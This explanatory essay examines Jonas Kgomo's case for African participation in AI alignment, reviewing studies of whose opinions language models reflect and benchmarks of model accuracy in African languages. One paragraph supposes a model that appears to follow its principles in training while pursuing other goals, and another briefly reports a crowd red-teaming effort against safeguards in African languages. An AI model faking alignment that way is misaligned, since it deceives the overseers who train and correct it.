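# Jonas Kgomo's case for African perspectives in AI alignment and safety

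## Jonas Kgomo, the Equiano Institute and the public record

Jonas Kgomo is a research engineer who founded and directs the Equiano Institute, a small organisation that works on AI and technological development in Africa. Since 2023, Kgomo has argued that people in Africa should have a larger role in making AI systems safe and deciding how they should behave. The argument appears in a funding proposal, some online comments, a talk, a benchmark paper with many authors and two forum posts. It draws on the overlapping fields of AI alignment and AI safety, and on research into how computers handle African languages.

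### Alignment, safety and whose values

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. After this first training, a model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further to answer questions, refuse some requests and keep to a certain tone. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) calls this later work "alignment" and adds that the word has no fixed meaning. Kgomo's argument depends on a broader sense, in which alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.

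People value different things. Suppose a woman in her first job asks a chatbot how much of her salary she should send home to her parents and younger siblings. One adviser would treat the money as hers, suggest that she save first, and help her set a limit on gifts. Another would put the family's needs first and help her plan the rest of her budget around them. Both answers are polite, accurate and safe. A developer who trains a model to favour the first answer has still taken a side, perhaps without noticing, and users in Lagos and Nairobi get that answer by default. The question "aligned to whom?" therefore applies even to a model that works exactly as its makers intended.

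Some users can change the default. Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, took Llama 2, a model whose parameters Meta lets others download, and trained it further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili. It then tuned the new model, UlizaLlama, to answer questions about healthcare, agriculture and other local matters, as a step towards a digital service for maternal health. *Decolonial AI Alignment* contrasts this with closed models, which run only on the provider's terms and whose users must accept the provider's ideas of right and wrong. This is slightly overstated, because developers can steer a closed model with written instructions and some providers sell limited retraining, though the provider decides how much steering to allow.

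AI safety is the wider work of preventing harm from AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's definition, which appears in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), includes security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental and technical harms as well as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It covers both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Hausa and a system that escapes human control. Many people who work on one of these problems rarely think about the other.

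Kgomo's own use of the terms does not follow that division. In a 2023 comment under *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, a proposal on Manifund, where donors choose projects to fund, Kgomo described the aim of technical alignment research as "reducing disparities, bias and suffering "s-risk" caused by AI". "S-risk" usually means a risk of suffering on a very large scale, far beyond a faulty system's unfair treatment of one group. Kgomo listed bias and s-risk together without explaining how they connect.

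A low-resource language has little digital text or speech available for training AI models, however many people speak it. Hausa has about 54 million native speakers and Yoruba about 40 million, according to estimates in *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024), yet both count as low-resource. Each African language makes up 0.01% or less of the text in commonly used training collections. English makes up more than two-thirds of the data for instruction training, the later stage in which a model learns to respond to requests, so the imbalance affects both what a model knows and how it learns to behave. Kgomo co-wrote *Uhura* with thirteen others. It is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions for comparing AI models, in six African languages.

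### Kgomo's training and work

Kgomo earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Istanbul University and a master's in computer science at the University of Sussex, then worked on early-stage software companies. In 2022 Kgomo joined a cohort of Entrepreneur First, a programme for people who want to start technology companies.

Another early project was the Progress Studies Journal. Progress studies is a loose field that asks why science, technology and living standards advance faster in some times and places than in others. Kgomo's Manifund entry calls the publication an overlay journal, which usually means one that selects and reviews papers already online elsewhere. Kgomo remained interested in the subject, and the Pulitzer Center's later profile, *Jonas Kgomo*, lists scientific progress and the institutions behind technological development among Kgomo's research subjects, along with machine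 learning and the spread and governance of AI.

By 2023 Kgomo was also doing independent research on AI safety and on language processing for African languages, according to a speaker biography in Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*. Kgomo also managed a mentorship programme at Cohere For AI, a research community attached to the AI company Cohere. Such communities became a model for the institute. When a commenter on Manifund doubted that a laboratory was the best way to find talent, Kgomo cited Cohere For AI and Masakhane, a volunteer network of researchers on African languages, as evidence that grassroots research works in Africa.

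Kgomo's newest project, which he is still developing, is Fair Work Kenya, an initiative on the future of work in the age of AI. In September 2026, the institute described what appears to be the same project, under the name Fair Work for AI Kenya, in an essay, Pulitzer Center's *From Invisible Labor to Worker-Led AI Accountability in Kenya* (2026). The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, funded the work with a small grant. The essay is about the Kenyans who label training data, moderate content and test AI systems for faults, and whose experience policymakers often overlook. These workers help make AI systems behave acceptably but usually have no say in what counts as acceptable.

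### The Equiano Institute

The organisation went by several names in its first year. Its funding proposal called it "the Equiano Project" and described it in the title as an alignment research lab for Africa, while the Cape Town workshop listed Kgomo as founder of "Equiano Research Lab". In the comments under the proposal, Kgomo was already using "Equiano Institute", the name the organisation kept.

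The institute's description changed too. In 2023, Effective Altruism UCT, a student society at the University of Cape Town, described it as a grassroots African AI safety lab that would train young Africans for alignment and governance research. About a year later, the institute called itself a "responsible AI research lab for Africa and the Global South". Responsible AI usually means work on fairness, transparency and accountability in systems already in use. Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of public-interest technology projects, lists the institute as a responsible AI lab that also researches technical alignment and governance.

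The institute's size depends on who counts as a member. Thirty days after the launch, Kgomo reported more than 40 researchers, including a few high-school students, on five projects of three to ten people each. The institute had no money then, and it wrote in a later progress update that all its research was still "on volunteer basis". The 40 are best understood as people who had signed up to help. Kgomo also wrote that most of the researchers came from Meta, MIT, Harvard, OpenAI and Cornell, so it is unclear how many lived in Africa.

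The institute's best-documented programme is a fellowship that combines training and research for people new to the field. In 2023 Kgomo wrote that the institute was organising a free online fellowship with GovAI, a research centre on AI governance that began in Oxford, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The institute later reported that it had run a fellowship on governance and technical alignment. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024) gives the founding year as 2024 and the stated purpose as the fairness and integrity of AI in the Global South, above all in African countries. At least one outside contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Nathan-Ross Adams*, introduces Adams, a South African researcher in AI law, as an Equiano Institute Fellow. This shows that the title is in use, but not how many people finished the programme or what they did next.

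The institute also leads two working groups. The Ubuntu AI Working Group, which Civic Tech Field Guide (2024) dates to 2024, brings together people and organisations concerned with AI ethics in Africa and the wider Global South. Its premise is that scarce computing power and data, along with social and political conditions, can make the failures of AI systems worse there. The second group, The Africa Oversight, is more technical and aims to evaluate AI systems by several methods and to write a framework of good practice for developing and deploying them in Africa. The only source on this group is the institute's own update, which sets out plans but does not name a system that the group has evaluated.

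The institute makes its largest claims about itself in the same Manifund update. It says it trained United Nations diplomats ahead of the Global Digital Compact, an international agreement on digital technology and AI, and that it consults for the UN's development programme and UNICEF, the UN children's fund. It also reports peer-reviewed papers at conferences including NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, but doesn't give their titles. These statements may well be accurate, but the institute is the only source for them here.

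The institute's claim to be supporting OpenAI's work on African languages has stronger evidence behind it. *Uhura* had three authors who worked at OpenAI, and the company paid for the development of the test sets and for access to its models. One of the three, Tyna Eloundou, was already an adviser to the Equiano Project in the 2023 proposal. This confirms a joint evaluation of models, but the institute's phrase, "developing multilingual language models", suggests a bigger role.

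### Where Kgomo makes the case

Two further texts come from the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and funds much AI safety work. An account there called Jonas K has a very small presence by the forum's standards, with two posts, nine comments and 20 points of "karma", a score based on other users' votes. The account is almost certainly Kgomo's, because its profile links to the Equiano Institute and one of its posts gives Jonas Kgomo as a contact.

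That post, *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by a team of four, proposes simulations for testing AI policy. *Decision Engines* (Huang, 2025), dated 10 January on the project's website, contains much of the same text. The forum version mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, so it must be at least a few months newer. The other post, *Things Going Surprisingly Well in AI (2025 Review)*, lists 50 developments in African AI. It is closer to Kgomo's case because it links local data to "long-run alignment".

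Kgomo gave the 2023 talk, "A Guided Walk Through the African AI Safety Landscape", at IndabaX South Africa, a national offshoot of the Deep Learning Indaba, Africa's best-known machine learning meeting. The other speakers covered AI governance in Africa and technical safety research. The organisers' page has only the title and the speaker's biography, with no slides or recording, so the talk helps to date Kgomo's interest but cannot support any particular claim.

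| Date | Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Proposal and comments on Manifund | Kgomo and the founding team; Kgomo alone in the comments |
| 2023 | IndabaX talk, in the programme of Effective Altruism UCT | Kgomo |
| About spring 2024 | Progress update on Manifund | Kgomo, for the institute |
| December 2024 | *Uhura*, by Bayes and colleagues | Fourteen authors, Kgomo among them |
| 2025 | *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* | Kgomo, Echo Huang and two others |
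| About the end of 2025 | *Things Going Surprisingly Well in AI (2025 Review)* | The Jonas K account, writing as "we" |

"Kgomo's case" is therefore a combination of short texts and joint work that Kgomo did not write as one argument. *Uhura* is a proper experiment with published results, but it has fourteen authors, and nobody outside the team can tell which sentences are Kgomo's. The Manifund comments are certainly Kgomo's, but their whole claim about values is one sentence and two links in a thread about money. It would be unfair to treat that sentence as a finished theory, but others can check its claim, as they can the claims in the texts on languages and on training researchers.

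The strongest case the texts support makes three claims. The first is that the opinions AI models express are closer to those of people in some other parts of the world than to those of people in Africa. The second is that the models are less accurate and more prone to falsehoods in African languages than in English. The third is that too few researchers in Africa have the training and support to work on AI safety, and that the field does worse without them.

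## Whose opinions and values AI models reflect

Replying to a possible donor in the last comment under the Manifund proposal, Kgomo wrote that global inclusion in AI development has limits, "hence opinions represented by the models are less similar to participants in Africa". Kgomo was attributing the gap in opinions to people in Africa having too small a part in building the models. Kgomo linked to one source on exclusion and one on opinions, but to none showing that the first causes the second.

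### Exclusion from AI development

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, collected figures on who does AI research. In a ranking based on papers at two major machine learning conferences in 2020, no African country made the top ten, and no African university or company made the top hundred. Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had 62 AI labs between them, only four of which were in Africa. About two-thirds of the staff worked in the United States, although about two-thirds of the labs were elsewhere.

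The "limits" in the title are mostly the limits of inclusion as a remedy. Technology companies were already including people in poorer countries, often by paying them to label data. Chan and colleagues think this changes little while others keep the profits and make the decisions. Workers at the labelling company Samasource, for instance, earned around $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Chan and colleagues would rather see governments build up their own AI industries, much as South Korea did with electronics, and local people run the labs. This is a stronger demand than Kgomo's sentence suggests, and it has little to do with opinions. The paper does not measure language models' output.

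### How GlobalOpinionQA works

On opinions, Kgomo linked to an interactive map from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The map is part of a 2023 study by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that pollsters had already asked people in many countries. The Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the questions, and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, supplied the other 353. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce.

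For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each answer, and the share of people in each country who chose it. They then scored how alike the two sets of percentages were, using 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, and averaged the scores over all the questions. If P is the model's split, Q the country's, and M the average of the two, then:

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

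KL(P‖M) measures how far P is from M. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all answers, where p and m are each answer's shares in P and M.

Suppose a model splits 80/20 between two answers and the people of country B split 40/60. The average of the two splits is 60/40. For the model, 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) is about 0.132, and the same sum for the country is about 0.117. The mean of these is about 0.125, and its square root is about 0.35. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.65. Country A, which splits 75/25, scores about 0.95. A perfect match would score 1, and two splits with no answer in common would score 0.

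The score ignores the order of the answers, so "agree strongly" is as far from "agree" as it is from "disagree strongly". A model also scores worse if it is too confident. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model matched all three countries poorly, so a model described as "most similar to the United States" may still be far from American opinion and only further from that of other countries.

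Durmus and colleagues put the questions in three ways:

- **As written.** The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. No African country is on that list, which is the basis of Kgomo's claim.
- **With a country named.** When the researchers asked how someone from a given country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's, sometimes as a caricature. Asked to answer as a Russian, the model put 74% on sex between unmarried adults being morally unacceptable. About 31% of Russians say so.
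- **In translation.** Putting the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

The data cover Africa unevenly. The published dataset, *llm global opinions*, has answers from at least fourteen African countries: Angola, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Mali, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Tunisia and Uganda. A later study took Libyan figures from the same data, which brings the count to fifteen. Up to 39 of the continent's 54 countries are therefore missing, and some of the samples, such as Angola's, are labelled "non-national". Pollsters also asked different questions in different places. Nine African countries have answers on air pollution but none on Germany's influence in the European Union, so two countries' scores may be based on different questions.

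### Does exclusion explain the mismatch?

Excluding Africans could affect a model's opinions in several ways. Africans write a small share of the text it learns from, few of them rate its answers during later training, and few help write the principles it is trained to follow. Durmus and colleagues thought the first two were likely causes, because their model had learned mostly from English text and most of the people rating its answers were North American. But they did not test this by changing the text or the raters. They also found that the amount of training on human ratings made no strong difference to whose opinions the model resembled, which complicates their explanation. Some of the model's principles were already meant to encourage perspectives from outside the United States, but these were evidently not enough.

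*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a study of groups within the United States, found that models trained on human feedback had shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The closest evidence from Chan and colleagues is that programs trained on large American- and European-centred image collections were worse at recognising a bridegroom from Ethiopia than one from the United States. Both findings make it plausible that the choice of data and raters shapes a model, but neither is about African opinion.

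A model from outside the West is the best test of whether models take on the opinions of the country that built them. If they do, DeepSeek-R1 should match people in China, because it comes from a Chinese company and works well in Chinese. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that it matched people in the United States more closely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.82 for China when asked in English. Asking in Chinese raised China's score only to 0.85. This is one model, and its makers may never have tried to match Chinese opinion. Still, the result suggests that a model built in Nairobi from the same mass of English text could end up with much the same opinions. To prevent this, African researchers would have to change the data or the training, which requires the decision-making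 power that Chan and colleagues wrote about.

### What newer models do

The model that Anthropic tested in 2023 is long out of date, but newer models still show the gap. Liu and colleagues put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to eight models and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions, using a score that does take account of the order of the answers. GPT-5 was the best match overall, with an average of 0.86. They gave the most detailed country scores for DeepSeek-R1, and Egypt came near the bottom of these with 0.79. On a question with four answers in order, that is like having to move each of the model's answers by about two-thirds of a step to match Egyptians, compared with a third of a step to match Americans. Libya also scored lower than expected, given how close Libyans are to the average of all the countries.

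The models matched Mongolia surprisingly well, so the divide is not simply between the West and everyone else. Translating questions into the local language also worked better than in 2023, improving the match in more than 82% of the cases that Liu and colleagues tried.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found a wider gap by choosing 55 questions on which countries disagree most. Claude Sonnet 4's answers correlated at 0.86 with Germany's, 0.77 with those of the United States and 0.28 with Libya's. On 31 of the 47 questions that allowed the comparison, Claude's answer was more extreme than the average of any country. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Plenty of individuals hold the same view, but a country can average 10 only if everybody answers 10.

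Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do now that his son has come out as gay. Adding "I'm writing to you from Nigeria", or naming Egypt or any of ten other countries instead, barely changed the substance of the advice. Claude deferred to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of its replies. Another copy of Claude judged the replies, though a person who checked 40 of them nearly always agreed with its judgments.

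AI models may have knowledge of what people in Africa think that they don't use in their answers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 13 pairings of a country and a language. Three were African: Egypt and Morocco in Arabic, and Kenya in English. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a country only reduced the average distance between its answers and those of people there from 0.343 to 0.336. Asking it to predict what a person from that country would say reduced the distance to 0.270. The distance could never reach zero because the model gave one answer, while people within a country give a range of answers. Egypt and Kenya were among the countries where prediction helped most.

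So these models encode more information about Egyptian and Kenyan opinion than their default answers show. The Kenyan result may not apply to all Kenyans, because the comparison included only those who took the survey in English, and their opinions may differ from those of Kenyans who took it in Swahili.

Kgomo's claim of a gap is therefore well supported for Egypt and Libya. It is much less certain for the continent as a whole, though the data to test it properly exist. Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion, covered at least 1,200 people in each of 39 countries in its 2023 round, and *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate people, already uses Afrobarometer data.

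### Should a model match its users' opinions?

Matching a population's opinions more closely does not always make a model better. The World Values Survey asks how justifiable it is for parents to beat their children, on a scale from 1 to 10. National averages range from 1.2 to 6.0, and Claude's answer is 1. Few people would want Claude to move towards 6 for users in the country with the highest average. Neither Durmus and colleagues nor Wedgwood and colleagues took a position on how closely a model should match people's opinions. Kgomo's claim describes a gap, and showing that someone should close it requires a further argument.

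Pourdavood outlines a good reply, which is that advice can take account of a person's situation without endorsing the majority's view. The father in Nigeria may need to know about legal dangers that a father in Sweden does not face, and a model can tell him about them without recommending that he reject his son. On many other questions, such as how much of a first salary to send home, several answers are reasonable, and it is fair to ask why people in Africa had no part in choosing the default answer.

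But Africa has no single set of values for a model to match. In the Pew data, 38% of South Africans call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, as do 60% of Kenyans, 81% of Ghanaians and 86% of Tunisians. The American figure is 16%, which puts South Africa closer to the United States than to Tunisia. People within each country also disagree, so a model that learned to give "the Tunisian answer" would misrepresent one Tunisian in seven.

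This objection does not refute Kgomo, who wrote of "participants in Africa" and not of African values. Models can match both Kenyans and Tunisians badly even if the two groups disagree with each other. The institute's plan for a test that captures differences between languages and cultures also fits that reading. But the objection does rule out a simple remedy, because a handful of African advisers could not speak for the continent, and a model with one "African" setting would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale.

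Better representation would also not fix a model that fails to follow anyone's intentions. If a fair assembly from all 54 African countries wrote the principles for a new model, and the model learned to appear to follow them during training while pursuing something else, the good principles would not make it safer. GlobalOpinionQA could not detect this problem because it records which answers a model picks, not what the model does when carrying out a task. The best reply is that both problems need solving, since even a perfectly obedient system would follow some people's intentions, and it would still matter whose. Kgomo's comment lists technical alignment research among the institute's aims.

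### Who should decide

Kgomo has written little about how people should choose a model's values. The nearest thing is an undated comment from the Jonas K account on the EA Forum. Most of it summarises other people's views. In its account, the researchers Carla Cremer and Igor Krawczuk see AI risk as an old problem of politics, power and control that already has solutions, and they want the study of threats to be based on evidence. The last sentence has no named source and reads as Kgomo's own view. According to that sentence, deliberative democracy, in which citizens learn about an issue and discuss it before they decide, has proved a better way to make decisions, and AI tools could extend it to many more people, provided that those people can see how the tools work.

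Deliberation is more promising than copying opinion polls, because participants can ask what a good rule would be and change their minds. Pourdavood describes a precedent in which about 1,000 people, all American, used an online platform to help write a model's constitution, the list of principles it learns to follow. The resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one with the researchers' own list. Kgomo does not say who would take part in an African version, or what would oblige a company to accept the result.

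Kgomo's co-written forum post, *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, instead proposes interviewing real people, building a simulated person from each interview, and placing these characters together in a virtual town of 200 to 400. Policymakers could then try out a policy such as a universal basic income and see who gains and who loses. The post cites research in which simulated versions of 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The team would set quotas for underrepresented groups, but admits that interviews alone cannot capture differences of personality and culture.

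That admission matters because the simulated people would run on language models, and a model that caricatures Russians could do the same to Ghanaians. A long interview should help, since it tells the model more about a person than their nationality. But even an accurate simulation would only predict what people want. Chan and colleagues complained that data labellers supply what AI companies need but have no say in what the companies build, and the people interviewed for a simulated town could end up in the same position.

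## How well AI models work in African languages

Kgomo's second claim, about accuracy and truthfulness in African languages, is easier to test than the one about opinions because most of the questions have a right answer. The most substantial evidence Kgomo has helped to produce is Uhura. Bayes and colleagues released it as a preprint in December 2024 and published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language data and evaluation. The scores below come from the preprint, and the LREC abstract includes the same models and conclusions.

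### What Uhura tests

Paid translators put two existing English tests into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and coordinators reviewed their work. One test, ARC-Easy, consists of multiple-choice questions from school science. The other, TruthfulQA, contains questions that many people get wrong because of false beliefs. One example is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds (they pass through the gut). Language models can pick up these false beliefs because they learn from text that people wrote.

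Bayes and colleagues tested the models "zero-shot", meaning with no worked examples in the prompt. This is close to how most people use a chatbot.

| Test | Model | English (% correct) | Average of African languages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | GPT-4o | 94.9 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Easy | o1-preview | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| TruthfulQA | o1-preview | 82.5 | 69.3 |
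| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 75.6 | 43.7 |

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o was wrong 19.6% of the time in English and 41.9% in the African languages. Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, got more than half of the African-language questions wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, had the smallest drop in accuracy from English to the African languages.

This is a safety matter partly because the subjects include health, law and finance. Someone who asks in Yoruba whether two medicines are safe together may act on the answer, and has fewer websites in Yoruba to check it against than an English speaker has in English. It also matters when companies decide whether a model is ready to release worldwide, because a truthfulness test in English overstates how truthful the model is in Yoruba.

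A model may score low on TruthfulQA because it misread the questions, not because it absorbed false beliefs. GPT-4o lost 18 points on school science and 22 on TruthfulQA, so poor comprehension could explain much of the drop in truthfulness. The person asking gets a wrong answer in either case, but a model that reads Hausa poorly needs more Hausa training data, while one that repeats myths needs better training in any language.

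Bayes and colleagues admit several limits. Translation adds noise, especially in technical questions, where a language may have no settled word for a scientific term. The test sets are also not perfectly parallel, so different questions may account for a small part of a gap between two languages. The subject matter is Western, and a test translated from English would never include a false belief about malaria that circulates mainly in Nigeria, even though that belief might do the most harm there. Uhura therefore measures whether a model stays truthful in Hausa, but not whether it suits the values or circumstances of Hausa speakers.

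### Do better models close the gap?

Newer models have replaced every model in that table. A sceptic could say that as models improve, they also get better at smaller languages, so special effort on African languages is a waste of money.

Early Uhura results give this some support. The system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's *GPT-4o* includes scores for successive models in five of the six languages, all except Zulu. On school science, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored an average of 51 points lower in those languages than in English, and GPT-4o scored 21 points lower. In Amharic, the score rose from 6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71% with GPT-4o. The earlier score is far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must often have failed to give a usable answer.

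The average gap between English and the African languages did not narrow on TruthfulQA. It was 23 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that the gap had narrowed in all the languages on both tests, but its own table shows that the TruthfulQA gap grew in Swahili and Yoruba between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models became much more truthful in African languages, but they improved at about the same rate in English.

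*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) covered 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, and found that models did much worse than in English on most tasks. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) introduced another large benchmark, Sahara, and found that models did reasonably well in a few African languages but badly in many Indigenous ones, for which there is little data.

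Three of Kgomo's co-authors on Uhura later helped write *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of which African languages are ready for safety testing. It compares models' scores on a shorter version of AfroBench with seven tasks and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 averaged 80.6 and 43.5. Gemma 3, the next generation, averaged 79.5 and 52.6 at the same size, so the African average rose by nine points while the English average fell by one. This fits the sceptic's prediction, although Gemma 3 still had a gap of 27 points.

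The strongest evidence for the sceptic comes from the newest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports its current Claude models' scores on a translated version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2% as high in Swahili as in English, and 98.5% as high in Yoruba. The gap with English has almost closed for these two languages on this kind of question.

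The gap between English and African languages remains in cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 94.0% of its English result in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. Anthropic doesn't publish the raw scores, but if both models got 90% of the questions right in English, Fable's error rate would rise from 10% in English to about 11% in Yoruba, and Haiku's to about 22%, the same doubling that Uhura found in GPT-4o. A clinic or school with little money is more likely to use a model like Haiku.

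### Where the gap remains

The gap in accuracy between English and African languages can widen as models get larger. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested open models on exam questions that professionals had translated into 16 African languages. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English, but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

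Grimbly was mainly interested in whether a model's confidence can at least indicate when it is likely to be wrong. If it can, a health service could let the chatbot answer the questions where its confidence is high and send the rest to a nurse. When comparing a question they got right with one they got wrong, the models had higher confidence in the right answer 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance.

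Suppose the service requires the chatbot to make no more errors in an African language than in English. Grimbly calculated that seven of the models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, could then answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. They could have answered about 51% if their confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. When asked to state their confidence in words, the models were less accurate in the African languages than the probabilities they gave to their answers.

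This may be partly because the questions are harder for the models in African languages, since the models' confidence is also a poor guide on the hardest English questions. Grimbly could not fully separate the two explanations. The study also did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better. But open models of this size are the ones a local organisation can afford to run on its own computers, as Jacaranda Health does with its Swahili assistant.

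Most African languages have no score. Of the more than 2,000 on the continent, Azime and colleagues could rank only 58, because the others were missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences that several larger tests draw on. They put the rest in the lowest category, as needing "foundational support". A score of 98.5% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, is weak evidence of how well a model works in a language with 50,000.

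AI models also tend to be more expensive to use in African languages, and this gap can outlast the one in accuracy. Companies usually charge by the token, and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cut African languages into more pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that a recent OpenAI tokenizer needs about 1.5 times as many tokens for Swahili as for English, 1.9 times as many for Yoruba and 7.4 times as many for Amharic, which has its own script. An Amharic speaker would pay about seven times as much for the same conversation and wait longer for it. Google's Gemma 4 needs only about 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, so the developer's choices make a large difference.

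A model can read a language well but know little about the place where people speak it. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate weak language skills from missing local knowledge. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about the country's official statistics, such as its fertility rate. The researchers put the questions to eight models in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, then asked equivalent questions about the United Kingdom and the United States.

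In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. Switching to Yoruba lowered their scores by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the British and American ones, where the models had known more of the answers in English. Letting them answer Yoruba questions in English raised scores by only about 2 points, so finding the Yoruba words for the answer was not the problem. The eight models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, and none scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language.

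These questions are hard even for a Nigerian, and 81 of the 100 answers come from a single survey report, so a model that had memorised that report would have scored very well. Afolabi and colleagues also don't describe giving the models a search tool, which might help a great deal. When they wrote similar questions in English for all 54 African countries, their best model got 96% right on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. So the best models know a lot about African culture and politics but lack the kind of statistics that a health ministry or a journalist would want.

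For everyday culture, language may be the larger obstacle. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of questions that native speakers wrote about African cultures, found that open models were less accurate in African languages than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell very little. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, an account of the work from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, adds that models also made mistakes on the cultural questions in English.

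The sceptic is therefore right about much of Kgomo's claim. The claim was true of every model tested in Uhura, but it is now nearly false for the best model answering exam questions in Swahili or Yoruba. It is still true of cheaper and smaller models, and probably of most languages that nobody has tested. The progress does not show that work like Uhura was unnecessary. Developers could see the gap only because people had translated the tests, and a company that can't measure a problem is unlikely to spend much on fixing it.

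### Tests written for Africa

Kgomo planned to move beyond translated questions with the institute's test of differences between languages and cultures. In its 2024 update on Manifund, the institute called this test "a more Plural MMLU" and described it as a "normative approach", which suggests that it would cover judgments about what is good or proper as well as facts.

Such a test is hard to design because some questions, such as how much to give one's parents, have no single correct answer. The test could accept different answers in different countries, or compare a model's answers with survey responses, as GlobalOpinionQA does. The update does not specify which approach to use, and the institute does not appear to have published the benchmark. Uhura came out later the same year, but it consists of translated English tests, the approach Plural MMLU was supposed to improve on.

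Other people have since written tests from African material, including NaijaFacts and *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026). *Multi-Hall-SA* uses government texts to test for spotting false statements by AI models in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Neither test covers values, so the gap that Plural MMLU was meant to fill remains.

The largest of these projects deals with misuse. In March 2026 GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions, invited people to look for weaknesses in AI models' safeguards in African languages. They received more than 42,000 attempts. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, the organisers kept 4,216 from 307 contributors and published them that July as the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark. A third of the tests are in Swahili, about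 a fifth are in Hausa, and 3.2%, or around 135, are in Akan. The subjects include illegal activity, misinformation and unsafe medical advice.

This benchmark is closer to safety in the usual sense than school science is, because it concerns whether a model refuses what it should. According to tech.africa, safeguards "routinely collapse" in languages with little data. That may be true, but the organisers published no scores for any model, so the benchmark does not yet support the claim.

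### Does local data improve alignment?

Kgomo's review of 2025 on the EA Forum is more optimistic than the earlier texts. It lists 50 developments, in a project called Frontier 2025, including datasets, research papers, working systems, partnerships and policies. Its main theme is that communities have begun to build large collections of speech and text under local control, which Kgomo calls "a shift from critique to infrastructure". Kgomo adds that money, computing power and reliable institutions are still in short supply, and that some of the entries will age poorly.

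On alignment, the review claims that models that learn from "locally grounded data" will better reflect people's social norms and needs, but it doesn't describe an experiment that shows this.

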